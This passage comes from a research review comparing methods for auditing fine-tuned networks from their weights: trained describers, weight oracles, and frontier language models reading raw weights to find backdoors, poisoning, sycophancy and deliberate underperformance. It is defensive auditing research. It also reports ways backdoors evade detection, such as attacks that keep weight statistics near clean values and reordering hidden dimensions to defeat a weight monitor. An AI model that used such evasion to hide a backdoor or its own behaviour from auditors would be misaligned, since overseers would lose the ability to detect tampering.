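In the main test, each model's topic appeared in its output only when the prompt began with a secret numerical code. Goel and colleagues trained DIT on 4,660 models and tested it on 100 with new topics. Another language model scored the answers from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical).

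| Base model | Ask directly | 20 questions | 20 questions with code | DIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.17 | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.08 | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.17 | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.12 | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

In the "20 questions" baseline, a second language model guessed the topic from the model's answers to ordinary questions. DIT did far better, and on the three larger models it roughly matched the version that was given the code. An agent that could question both the base and fine-tuned models did worse than the fixed 20 questions.

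DIT needs many labelled models. On Qwen3-4B, it scored 3.24 when trained on 72 models and 4.49 when trained on 582. Each of these models cost less than two cents to train, and the full set cost about $75, not counting the cost of the training text.

DIT also worked on adapters of rank up to 64 and on triggers made of an invisible character. When all of the test models' weights were trained, it still scored 4.58 for Gemma3-4B, but its score fell to 2.75 for Qwen3-4B.

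In a second test, models learned to write stories about one news event, and a new DIT adapter had to recover the headline. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. Asking the model for a story and having another model summarise it scored 3.65 and 4.11. This simple baseline worked well because the behaviour was not hidden.

DIT failed on kinds of behaviour it had not been trained on. The adapter trained on topics scored at most 1.25 on news, and the one trained on news scored at most 1.22 on topics. A version trained to report the secret code got none right in 100 attempts on each of the five base models. Goel and colleagues suggest that recovering a trigger may be inherently harder than triggering the behaviour and naming it, much as it is hard to find an input that produces a given cryptographic hash.

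*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to larger models and more varied behaviours. On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. However, the answers produced with the adapter often described behaviours from its own training set that the model did not have. For two models that were deliberately underperforming, 33% of answers described this behaviour, but so did 16% of answers from models that were not underperforming.

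Training settings affect these tools as well as norms. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) found that DIT described models less accurately when they were fine-tuned with a different learning rate or number of epochs from the models in its training set. Adding averages of pairs of fine-tuned models to the training set reduced the problem and raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

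### What a direct comparison would need

Goel and colleagues compared DIT only with ways of questioning the model. They plotted the norm of the weight difference in each layer but did not try to predict topics from it. No one appears to have compared a trained describer directly with norms or singular vectors.

The AuditBench results come closest. If the ends of the two ranges for rank-one cutting are the success rates for the two kinds of training against confessing, they average about 60%, almost the same as the 59% for introspection adapters. But the two studies questioned the models differently. They also used different models: the introspection adapter study used mainly a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while the adapters analysed in the rank-one cutting study came from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A fair test would use the same models, questions and number of guesses for both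 methods.

DIT's main test cannot provide this comparison because its weight differences already have rank one. Cutting them to rank one would leave the models unchanged, so they would score the same as the uncut models do when asked directly, about 1.1 to 1.2. The adapters of ranks 2 to 64 would be a better test.

A baseline could also use norms or singular vectors to describe a model by finding similar ones. For Qwen3-4B, each weight difference has 252 norms, one for each of seven matrices in 36 layers. The baseline could find the training model with the closest norms and give that model's topic as its guess. A second version could match models by the cosines between their top singular vectors. If the norms scored well, the test would be easier than it looks. They probably would not score well, because the models all had the same training settings and differed only in topic.

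Until someone runs such a test, the choice depends on what the auditor has and needs. Computing a norm requires only the two models, and it can show that something unusual happened. For example, an attacker could defeat WeightWatch by reordering a model's hidden dimensions, but Zhong and Raghunathan note that this would make the norm of the weight difference suspiciously large. A singular vector also requires no labelled models, and it can be used to locate a change, monitor it and sometimes reverse it, but people have to work out its meaning from examples. A trained describer answers in words, but training it takes hundreds or thousands of labelled models, and the answer may be false. An auditor can check the answer by prompting the model for the reported behaviour, though this is much harder when the behaviour depends on a trigger that the describer cannot name.

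## A language model trained to answer questions about weights

Diff Interpretation Tuning and its successors run the fine-tuned model and work only on copies of one base model. Kabra and colleagues wanted an outside auditor that could answer questions about another network's weights without running the network or subtracting a base model. They call this auditor a weight oracle. It is a language model that takes the weights as input, and it extends the idea of Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

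Training data is an obvious obstacle. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* proposes the same extension and calls training the weakest part of the proposal, because nobody has a collection of fully understood networks to learn from. Kabra and colleagues avoided this problem by building thousands of tiny networks with known faults. None of these networks had a backdoor, but linear classifiers on weights need labelled backdoored networks.

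### How weights become tokens

Each network under study is a transformer with one attention layer, one MLP and about 2,000 weights, not counting its embeddings. It takes four tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 and assigns them to one of ten classes. The oracle is Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with three billion parameters.

A language model normally turns each piece of text into a vector, which for this model has 2,048 entries. Kabra and colleagues make vectors of the same length from the weights. They cut every matrix into rows of 8 or 16 numbers, and each row becomes one token:

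token = P·row + τ

P is a learned matrix that expands the row to 2,048 numbers, and τ is a learned vector that marks which matrix the row came from. An 8 × 8 matrix therefore becomes eight tokens. The question follows as ordinary text.

In a preliminary task, the language model received a random matrix W and vector h and had to say which of the ten entries of W·h was largest. With the markers, its accuracy stayed near 10%, the rate for guessing, for about 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%. Without them, it never improved, and Kabra and colleagues say this is because the model could not tell the matrix from the vector.

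### The 45% wall

Before asking about backdoors, Kabra and colleagues checked whether the language model could use weights at all, by training it to simulate the small networks. They first asked it to compute the whole MLP block in one go:

output = h + W₂·GELU(W₁·h)

Here h is the block's input and GELU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. This attempt got stuck at what they call the "45% wall" and did no better than a classifier given only h (45.1%). The formula shows why h alone is so informative about the right class, since the block adds h to the result unchanged. With ten classes, 45% is far above guessing, so without the h-only baseline it would have looked like partial success at reading weights.

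They then had the language model perform only the multiplications by weight matrices, five for each run of the small network, and left everything else to ordinary code. This version was 99.0% accurate on networks it had not been trained on. This result shows that the language model can extract usable numbers from weight tokens, but ordinary code could do the five multiplications exactly. As Ahmed stresses, the result does not show what a general-purpose model can do without such training.

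### Training on harmless faults

Kabra and colleagues generated about 4,400 networks for the oracle. About 18% were normal, and the rest had faults they call benign pathologies. In 32% of the networks, the fault was in the attention layer's value and output matrices, which carry information from one position in the sequence to another. Some of these networks had both matrices multiplied by a factor between 1.1 and 1.8, and others had an extra rank-one component. Another 16% had learned shortcuts. The remaining faults included added noise, dead neurons and unbalanced final layers.

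One of the shortcuts made a particular token lead to a particular class wherever it appeared, and Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that this is the nearest thing to a backdoor in the training set. All the backdoors in their tests also have a single trigger token and a single target class. The oracle's training set had no backdoored networks, but it included networks that behaved similarly and had the main trace of an ordinary backdoor, which is strengthened value and output matrices.

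The oracle learned to answer 17 questions. About half concern quantities that a formula gives exactly, such as the overall norm, the ratio of the value and output norms to the query and key norms, or the largest singular value's share of the total. Much of the training therefore taught the oracle to estimate weight statistics and report them in words. Other questions, such as whether the network has learned a shortcut for a specific input, are harder to reduce to a formula.

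Backdoor detection uses 13 of the 17 questions. The appendix lists all 17 without marking which ones are used, so it is unclear how many of the 13 are about plain statistics.

### From answers to a score

The oracle chooses each answer from a fixed list of short ones. A suspicious answer adds to the network's anomaly score and a normal answer lowers it, by an amount that depends on how strongly the oracle prefers that answer. For one backdoored network, the oracle's answers were "large" for the value and output weights (+24.3) and "strong" for the main pathway through them (+19.9), and the total over all questions was +93.5. For a typical clean network, the same two questions gave −7.8 and −14.4, and the total was −55.5.

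Another backdoored network scored −56.5, so any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag that clean network. Kabra and colleagues explain that this backdoor had barely changed the weights. However, the largest singular value's share was 0.36, compared with about 0.27 in normal training networks. That statistic alone might have been enough to detect the backdoor, depending on how much normal networks vary.

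The main results use a weighted average of the 13 scores. The paper does not explain how Kabra and colleagues chose the weight for each question. If they used backdoored networks to choose these weights, the oracle's results benefited from information that its training was meant to exclude.

### Results by attack type

The test set had 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks. Kabra and colleagues compared the oracle with two fixed statistics: the total norm of the weights and a composite that combines the strength of the value and output matrices with the concentration of their singular values. The table gives the AUROC for four types of backdoor.

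| Type of backdoor | Total norm | Attention-pathway composite | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, working through attention | 0.410 | **0.927** | 0.889 |
| Trained to keep the statistics near clean values | 0.396 | 0.802 | **0.822** |
| Working mostly outside the attention pathway | 0.475 | 0.516 | **0.744** |
| Deliberately weak | 0.595 | 0.445 | **0.774** |

The composite does best on backdoors that use the pathway it measures, and no better than guessing on those that avoid this pathway or barely strengthen it. The oracle scores between 0.74 and 0.89 across the four types. It averages 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the composite, so someone who cannot predict the type of attack would do better with the oracle.

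The paper's text gives different numbers for what appears to be the first row: a five-run average of 0.93 for the oracle, 0.752 for the composite, and 0.445 for the norm. The appendix does not explain the difference, and 0.752 is not the composite's average over the four types either. The oracle is well ahead of the composite on ordinary backdoors if 0.752 is right, but slightly behind if 0.927 is.

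Neither lead in the first two rows of the table means much with so few networks. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates the variance of an AUROC of A, given n₁ positive and n₀ negative cases:

variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). If the 50 backdoored networks were split evenly, each type had about 12. The standard error is then about 0.05 for the composite's 0.927 and 0.06 for the oracle's 0.889, which is more than the gap between them. The oracle's leads in the last two rows are 0.23 and 0.33, or roughly 1.8 and 2.7 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. These are rough figures. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* found that the formula agreed closely with a method that uses the full data, but least well in two cases with only eight and sixteen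 positives.

The norm mostly scores below 0.5, so backdoored networks tended to have slightly smaller norms than clean ones. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026), Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues score each statistic in whichever direction works better, because the direction can change from one base model to another. Doing the same here would raise the norm's scores only to between 0.53 and 0.60. These weak scores offer some reassurance that the clean and backdoored networks did not differ greatly in training length, since a large difference would probably have shown up in the norm.

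### A learned tool can fail in the same way

Kabra and colleagues also trained a version of the oracle that started from parts of the simulator, which had already learned to multiply by weight matrices. It scored 0.974 on ordinary backdoors, higher than the composite and the original oracle. But it scored 0.566 on backdoors outside the attention pathway and 0.496 on weak ones, similar to the composite's scores.

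The two versions had the same kind of training and differed only in their starting point. Learning from weights therefore does not guarantee the steadiness of the original oracle, which may depend on details of the training.

Kabra and colleagues cite the adapter study by Pitzalis and colleagues as independent evidence that statistical detectors fail when the attack changes. That study supports only part of the argument, because the learned detector PEFTGuard's performance dropped more on unseen attacks than the spectral statistics' did.

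### A fairer rival

Two fixed statistics are weak baselines for the oracle, a three-billion-parameter model. One is a norm that Kabra and colleagues include as a null hypothesis, and the other measures a single pathway. The oracle was trained on thousands of networks and combines 13 answers about many parts of the weights. Its advantage could come from the variety of what it measures rather than from the language model.

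Kabra and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to the oracle's activations at each layer to separate clean from backdoored networks. Within the first 11 of its 36 layers, such a probe already reached an AUROC of 0.88. The score dipped in the middle layers and rose to 0.93 in the last two. They liken the early stage to what the baselines do. Unlike the oracle, the probes were trained on labelled backdoored networks, so 0.88 is not directly comparable with the oracle's own scores. But it suggests that fairly simple features of the weights carry most of the signal. Fitting the same regression to a list of layer statistics would show whether even those 11 layers are needed.

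A fairer rival would be an anomaly detector that uses many statistics and trains on the same harmless networks. For example, it could compute norms, quantiles and singular values for every matrix in the normal networks, of which there were about 800, and measure how far a new network lies from them. The Mahalanobis distance is a standard way to do this:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the new network's list of statistics, μ is the average list for normal networks and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the statistics vary together. Suppose two statistics have a correlation of 0.8 in normal networks. A network in which both are one standard deviation above average has a D² of 1.1. If one is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, D² is 10. A network can therefore stand out even when each statistic looks normal by itself, and the detector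 does not need to know in advance whether a backdoor raises or lowers a norm.

Kabra and colleagues did not test a smaller detector trained on the same faults, and they call the question open. Results from other settings suggest that one could do well. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested statistics of the final layer on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers. A detector based on one statistic, the average weight for each class, caught 64% of the backdoored networks and flagged 11% of the clean ones. It caught 76% on traffic signs but only 15% on handwritten digits. A detector that averaged 62 statistics caught 96% overall, with at least 87% on every dataset, and flagged 4% of the clean networks. It achieved this consistency without a language model, and similar consistency distinguishes the oracle from the composite. However,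 Yu and colleagues used backdoored networks to set the thresholds for both detectors.

Other detectors need only clean examples. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the changes that clean fine-tuning causes in a network. The detector had an average accuracy of 0.95 over four datasets and eight attacks. This shows that a detector fitted only to clean examples can work, but it doesn't show that weight statistics would be enough, because this detector uses activations on clean inputs rather than weights.

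The statistic in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* is the closest existing match, since it uses weights and needs only a few clean fine-tuned models to compare against. It ranks tokens by how strongly the weight difference acts on them. The raw rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw score was unrelated to backdoors. Converting each token's score to standard deviations above its average across the clean models removed this shared pattern.

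In the same work, a statistic fitted to clean reference models wrongly flagged two of six clean models when their training settings differed from those of the reference models. After every weight difference was rescaled to the same norm, the statistic flagged neither of them and still detected every backdoor. Both the oracle and any baseline compared with it would need a similar test on models trained with different settings.

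### Precision when backdoors are rare

On ordinary backdoors, the oracle can detect 94% of the backdoored networks if the user accepts that it will also flag 20% of the clean ones. In a test set that is half backdoored, about 82% of the flagged networks really have a backdoor. This share is the detector's precision, and it depends on how common backdoors are:

precision = (detection rate × prevalence) / (detection rate × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

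If 1% of networks are backdoored, the oracle would correctly flag 94 out of 10,000 networks and wrongly flag 1,980, so its precision would be about 4.5%.

The AUROC is the same in both cases. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that people can therefore misjudge how reliable a detector is when positives are rare. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* defends the curve behind the AUROC because the curve is supposed to be independent of prevalence. Prevalence still matters a lot to a user, though. In that paper's own example, precision at the same point on the curve falls from 0.87 when one case in ten is positive to 0.39 when one in a hundred is.

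The oracle could still serve as a first filter. It would pass 7,926 networks, only six of them backdoored, and leave 2,074 for a slower method to check. For half of the flagged networks to be backdoored, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.95% at the same detection rate. Yu and colleagues reached that false-positive rate on their image classifiers, while detecting 97% of the backdoored ones, by selecting statistics separately for each dataset and architecture.

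### Larger networks

All these results come from networks with about 2,000 weights. Kabra and colleagues expect the method to require too much compute beyond a few million weights, because every row adds a token. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, can take in 131,072 tokens at once. Even if each token held 4,096 weights, they would cover only 6.7% of a model its size, according to iter.ca's notes.

Fine-tuning adapters are a much smaller input. *LoRAcles* (2026) trains language models to answer questions about adapters for models with 14 billion and 70 billion parameters, using up to 100,000 training adapters. It reports the best results so far on AuditBench and some success at describing backdoor triggers in words, which Diff Interpretation Tuning could not do. But the trained models are prone to hallucination and describe only the most prominent changes in behaviour.

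## General-purpose language models given raw weights

A weight oracle needs training on thousands of small networks before it can answer questions about weights. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could answer such questions without training for the task. They gave it a network's weights as rows of numbers and asked what the network had learned to do. They call this weight-space programming, a term that also covers writing new networks and editing existing ones. Other groups have since reproduced several of their results on writing and editing networks.

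Four of their eight experiments test reading. The table gives the results, along with those of *Same Fix, Different Weights*, which repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 on newly trained networks. Copying heads are the parts of a language model's attention that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it the first time. A sycophantic model agrees with whatever answer the user suggests.

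| Task | Access | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | Weights only | 4 of 4 networks | 14 of 20 attempts |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | Weights only | 3 of 3 generators | 9 of 15 attempts |
| Name a small language model's training language | Weights and Python | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Find its copying heads | Weights and Python | Exact in 3 of 3 models | Strongest head found in 15 of 15 attempts |
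| Pick the sycophantic model of a pair | Weights and Python | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |
| The same | Attention patterns as well | 3 of 3 pairs | 6 of 6 attempts |

The first two rows are the only ones in which Astra worked from the printed numbers alone. Matthew Honnibal objected that the phrase "natively reading weights" covers very different setups, and that every experiment on language models gave Astra access to Python. This access matters for any comparison with weight statistics, because a model with Python can compute any of those statistics itself.

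### The first layer as a map

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day repeat of the experiments at the Alan Turing Institute. The team showed each of the four original game networks to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 three times, and each model named the right game in all 12 runs. With the image generators, Astra named the right shape in all nine runs and Claude in eight of nine.

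Shuffling the weights within each matrix reduced both models' performance to chance. Shuffling preserves every moment and quantile of a matrix's weights, so the models cannot have recognised the games from those statistics.

The same control showed that a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was guessing. It named the game or shape in 11 of 28 runs (39%), but it was also right in 4 of 14 runs with shuffled weights (29%), and it answered "Pac-Man" for seven of the eight shuffled game networks. Qwen3.8-27B named the right game in 38% of runs with real weights and 15% with shuffled ones, so it was getting some information from the weights.

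Shuffling cannot rule out statistics that depend on position, because it also moves weights away from the inputs they belong to. In the game networks, these positions have an obvious meaning. The input is a 10 × 10 grid with several channels, and the prompt explains what each channel shows, such as the player, moving objects or rewards. Every first-layer weight therefore belongs to a known square and a known kind of object. For each square and channel, one can compute the norm of the 32 weights that leave that input:

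norm(square, channel) = √(Σw²)

Reordering the hidden units leaves this norm unchanged.

Goworek and colleagues drew these norms as heatmaps, an idea they credit to Sean Goedecke, who had done it in a few lines of code for a November 2026 blog post arguing that language models are not superhuman at reading weights. The player channel shows a row along the bottom for Breakout, a column for Pong, the maze corridors for Pac-Man and a vertical band for Freeway. These patterns appear because a square that no object enters contributes nothing to the gradient, so its weights keep their small initial values. Each map is therefore close to a record of where objects went during training, and someone who knows the games can recognise much of it at a glance.

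### Three games that Astra had not seen

To find out whether Astra reads more than this map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three further games and asked about each network three times:

- In Whac-A-Mole, moles appear in nine fixed holes. The player walks to a mole and hits it with the "no-op" action, which normally does nothing.
- In the asteroid game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship, which patrols the bottom row and fires at it.
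- In the shooter, the player never leaves the middle row, and the "up" and "down" actions fire at targets above and below.

Astra recovered the layout in every run. It found the three-by-three grid of holes, for example, and the asteroid's moving goal on the bottom row. An earlier network with much less training had used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six, so it was not simply recalling how Whac-A-Mole looks. It called that network's game a treasure hunt, but named Whac-A-Mole in all three runs with the fully trained network.

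Astra mostly failed to identify how the games work. It described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and it interpreted the hitting action as one the player avoids, because that action had the lowest bias. It never identified that the spaceship fires at the asteroid. All three of its answers for that game were "Frogger", although its description of the layout was almost exact.

The shooter was a partial exception. In one run, Astra inferred that "up" and "down" must do something other than move, because they had strong, specialised weights even though the player never changes row. It concluded with 64% confidence that they fire at targets. The inference used information from beyond the first layer's map, so some of the mechanics can be read from the weights. But in the other two runs, Astra described the targets as things to catch.

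An auditor would mostly want to know about mechanics, such as what an action does and when the network chooses it. The heatmap shows little of this, and Astra's answers usually added little to what the heatmap shows.

### Answers from memory

The networks in *Same Fix, Different Weights* play Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory. The order of those bytes has nothing to do with the screen, so the networks have no map of the screen. Given the raw weights, Claude still named Pong and Freeway in all five attempts and Breakout in four of five, but never Ms. Pac-Man.

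Claude's explanations show that it looked for the bytes with unusually large first-layer weights. The bytes it picked were almost exactly those with the largest norms. For Pong and Breakout, it then matched them to published lists it remembered of what each byte holds. In Breakout, for instance, bytes 99 and 101 hold the position of the ball. For Ms. Pac-Man, it also found the bytes that stood out but remembered no list that fit them. A short program could probably do the same by computing 128 norms and looking up the bytes with the largest norms in those lists, although Claude also used the output layer and relied on it most for Freeway.

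Claude relied on memory and misidentified tasks when a network's shape suggested a familiar one. Four networks for simple control tasks had unused inputs and outputs added so that their shapes would not reveal the tasks. The padded shape, eight inputs and four outputs, accidentally matched that of LunarLander, a well-known benchmark. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, though only one of the four tasks was LunarLander.

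A second version had ten inputs and five outputs, which happened to match a more obscure benchmark, and Claude named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts. The other seven replies were correct, and they were the only ones that mentioned padding or unused inputs. In one of them, Claude reasoned that unused inputs get no gradient and so keep the pattern of their initial weights. It counted six inputs without this pattern and correctly named a task with six inputs. Claude could therefore work out the answer from the weights, but it usually relied only on the number of inputs and outputs.

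Familiar answers also explain some of the scores in the first table. Claude answered "English" all 15 times it was asked about a language model's training language, so it was right only about the English model. All its descriptions of the network that draws circles were of handwritten digits, and one was marked correct because it mentioned a ring. However, Claude recognised all ten untrained networks, so it did not attribute a task to every set of weights.

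### Permuted labels

Ahmed designed controls to separate what Claude Opus 5.5 calculates from what it remembers. The image classifiers came from five datasets, and Claude had no tools.

Claude's arithmetic was often accurate. For example, a batch normalisation layer stores variances that start at 1, and each training update keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the current batch's variance. After three updates, 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value remains. In networks that had stopped after three updates, Claude saw values near 0.729 and inferred that training had lasted about three steps.

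In another case, the prompt described the input as colour images, but they were grey Japanese characters copied into three identical channels. Identical channels receive identical gradients, so any difference between their weights comes from initialisation, where it cannot exceed 0.385. Claude found no larger difference and correctly concluded that the images were grey. However, this test cannot reliably distinguish grey images from colour ones, because two networks trained on colour photographs of food also stayed under the limit. Claude then misidentified the dataset as MNIST.

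In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Claude identified several hidden units whose weights to outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 have one sign and whose weights to the other six outputs have the opposite sign. In the standard label order, those four outputs are vehicles and the other six are animals. A fixed formula also gives this split, because the first principal component of the output weights separates the two groups.

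Ahmed then made two altered copies of this network. One had its outputs reordered, with the vehicles at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. The other had its values shuffled within each array.

| Network | Test accuracy | Dataset named | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.36% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| Outputs reordered | 82.37% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| Weights shuffled | 7.78% | CIFAR-10, as a best guess | 45% |

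With the outputs reordered, Claude still found the group at outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, so it was reading the weights. But it used the standard order to interpret the group, and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. For example, it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse. A reader who followed visual features through the network could have recognised vehicles at any output.

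Claude named the same famous dataset when given the shuffled copy, a network that no longer worked, so the name is weak evidence that it read the weights. It reported that the split between vehicles and animals was missing, but did not identify the weights as shuffled. It still claimed to see signs of natural colour images, citing a gap between channels in the first layer. That gap appeared in three of the 16 filters before shuffling and two afterwards.

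Familiar datasets also shaped Claude's answers about less familiar images. One classifier identified land cover in satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude described it, with 70% confidence, as a classifier of animal photographs. Claude correctly linked a green feature to output 4, which stands for trees, but called that output "frog".

The label permutation was run only once, with a prompt that invited Claude to name a well-known dataset. Ahmed also notes that following about 125,000 weights by hand within one reply may be impossible for any reader. The results therefore only show what Claude does without a calculator, and it might be able to trace a network's computation with one.

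### Picking out a poisoned model

Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could find a tampered model without running it, which is the use that matters most for safety. They gave Astra the weights of two models as text files, told it that one was poisoned or malicious, and asked which. Astra could read and write files but not run code.

In the first two tests, both models were small language models with 190 million parameters. The poisoned one produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. The poisoned examples were spread throughout training in one version and added in extra training at the end in the other. The later tests used adapters for a model with 800 million parameters. Some malicious adapters made the model always lie or run a scam, while others hid a backdoor that made it insert harmful links or refuse to help.

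For n pairs, the chance of getting at least k right by guessing is

P = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed over i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs out of n. For seven out of ten, this is (120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or 17%.

| Suspicious model | Right answers | Chance by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Poisoned by extra training | 7 of 10 | 17% |
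| Adapter that lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

Only the first and third results are clearly better than guessing. Their odds still overstate the evidence, because the formula treats every run as independent. The ten runs in the first row used the same pair of models, and Astra gave the same reason each time. Anyone who applied one arbitrary rule to that pair would get either all ten right or all ten wrong. Similarly, the 32 runs in the third row used only two harmless and two malicious adapters.

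In the first test, Astra based its answer on a real difference between the two models. A few special tokens almost never occur in ordinary text, so in the clean model their embeddings (the vectors that represent them) still looked freshly initialised. In the poisoned model, training had changed them. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but the changes probably came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. Comparing the norm of each token's embedding in the two models might well reveal the same difference.

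For the model poisoned by extra training, Astra mostly cited the weights for the end-of-text token and wrongly concluded that the model had learned to stop early. For the lying and scamming adapters, it relied partly on which layers had changed most, a comparison of norms that can also reflect differences in harmless training data.

Astra did not find a trigger or describe the malicious behaviour in any of the 64 runs with backdoored adapters. The fixed statistic in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* did find part of the trigger in ordinary backdoors. The two results come from different models and backdoors, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the statistic is worth running first.

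### A planted leak

One study compared language models with weight statistics on the same networks. In a supplement to *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science*, a paper mostly about writing networks, Alvi and Arróyave (2026) planted a fault and asked Claude models to find it.

Each network predicts a property of a material from 51 unnamed inputs. During training, one input contained the correct answer plus some noise, so the network learned to rely on it. In the test data, the same input was pure noise, so the predictions were less accurate. The language models had to find this leaked input from the weights and remove its influence, without a calculator or code. A random guess would identify the leaked input one time in 51.

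Alvi and Arróyave compared the models with two fixed formulas. The column norm is the norm of all the first-layer weights that leave an input. The path gain ignores the ReLUs and multiplies the weights along every route from the input to the output, then adds up the products:

gain = |w₃W₂W₁|

Here W₁ and W₂ are the first two weight matrices and w₃ is the final row of weights. The result is a list with one value per input.

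Suppose a network has two first-layer units, and each adds its value directly to the output. If one input has weights 3 and −3 to these units, its column norm is 4.2, but its path gain is zero because the two paths cancel. An input with weights 2 and 2 has a smaller norm, 2.8, but a path gain of 4. The two statistics therefore rank these inputs in opposite orders.

| Method | Leaks found in 11 networks |
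|---|---|
| Path gain | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 |
| Column norm | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 |

The best model only matches the path gain. Sonnet and Haiku each made a single find, which would happen by chance in about one of five sets of 11 guesses.

The models also succeeded and failed on the same kinds of network as the path gain did. They did well on networks that predict heat capacity. On those that predict bulk modulus (resistance to compression), a legitimate input dominates the first layer, and the two strongest models removed that input instead, usually with more than 80% confidence. Overall, Fable's edits lowered the mean R² on test data from 0.35 to 0.21 and Opus's lowered it to 0.14, while correct repairs would have raised it to 0.57.

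A session that Alvi and Arróyave reproduce in full gives more direct evidence of Fable's method than the similarity between its results and a formula's. Fable first looked for columns with large entries and found that input 30 had the largest sum of squares, about 0.63 compared with 0.4 for a typical column. It then estimated how strongly each first-layer unit affects the output and combined this with the weights of two candidate inputs. Input 30 had a gain of about 0.21, while the contributions from input 31 nearly cancelled. By its own account, Fable worked out both statistics by hand, at least for the inputs it considered.

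Alvi and Arróyave report no case in which a language model extracted information from trained weights that a simple statistic did not also capture. The study covered only eleven networks, too few to settle the question, and none of the language models could run code.

### Models that can run code

The evidence is more favourable when models can run Python. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Claude received the middle layers of small language models without the parts that connect them to text. It multiplied the matrices of each attention head, studied their spectra and measured how strongly earlier heads feed later ones. The heads it chose included the strongest copying head in all 15 runs, and each scored higher on a test of copying than every head it left out. Researchers had already published this method, but the prompt did not suggest it.

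Claude also picked the sycophantic model from each of three pairs trained identically except for the answers they learned to give. It noted early on that it could not identify the sycophantic model from the size of the difference between the two, since subtracting in either order gives the same norm. It therefore measured how strongly each attention head copies answer labels such as "A" or "B" from the input to the output. Late heads in one model of each pair copied labels far more, and Claude correctly chose that model in all six attempts.

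This copying score is itself a fixed formula computed from the weights, so the result does not show that weight statistics fail in general. Claude worked out which statistic would answer the question. Computing the score requires the models' vocabulary and embeddings, which Claude had. It is unclear whether Astra had both in the original experiment. Claude's six correct answers are also weaker evidence than six independent ones would be, because it named the same head in both attempts on each pair. Random guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight.

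*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested more models. Ten of its 42 tasks involve reading weights, such as using the change in a fine-tuned model's weights to identify what it learned. Agents may analyse the weights with Python but not run the network. To stop them from using remembered positions, the benchmark rotates and reorders hidden dimensions without changing the network's function.

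On a scale from 0 to 1, the reading scores were 0.928 for GPT-6.1-sol, 0.744 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.671 for Haiku 5.5, 0.656 for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.470 for DeepSeek v4-flash. Runs that the benchmark's automatic checks flag for possible cheating score zero until a person reviews them, so the true scores may be higher.

These scores show that current models can do many reading tasks with code, but not whether they beat weight statistics. Marasini and colleagues checked that reference solutions beat simple baselines on 39 of the 42 tasks, but did not report the baselines' scores for the reading tasks. The Claude models also did no better than guessing on the related question of whether a language model lacks an ability or has one that something else in its weights is blocking.

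### Tasks on which standard statistics fail

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for language models. Its benchmark counts a problem only if a fixed set of simple methods, including standard weight statistics and matrix decompositions, fails on it. A correct answer therefore shows that the model did more than apply one of these methods.

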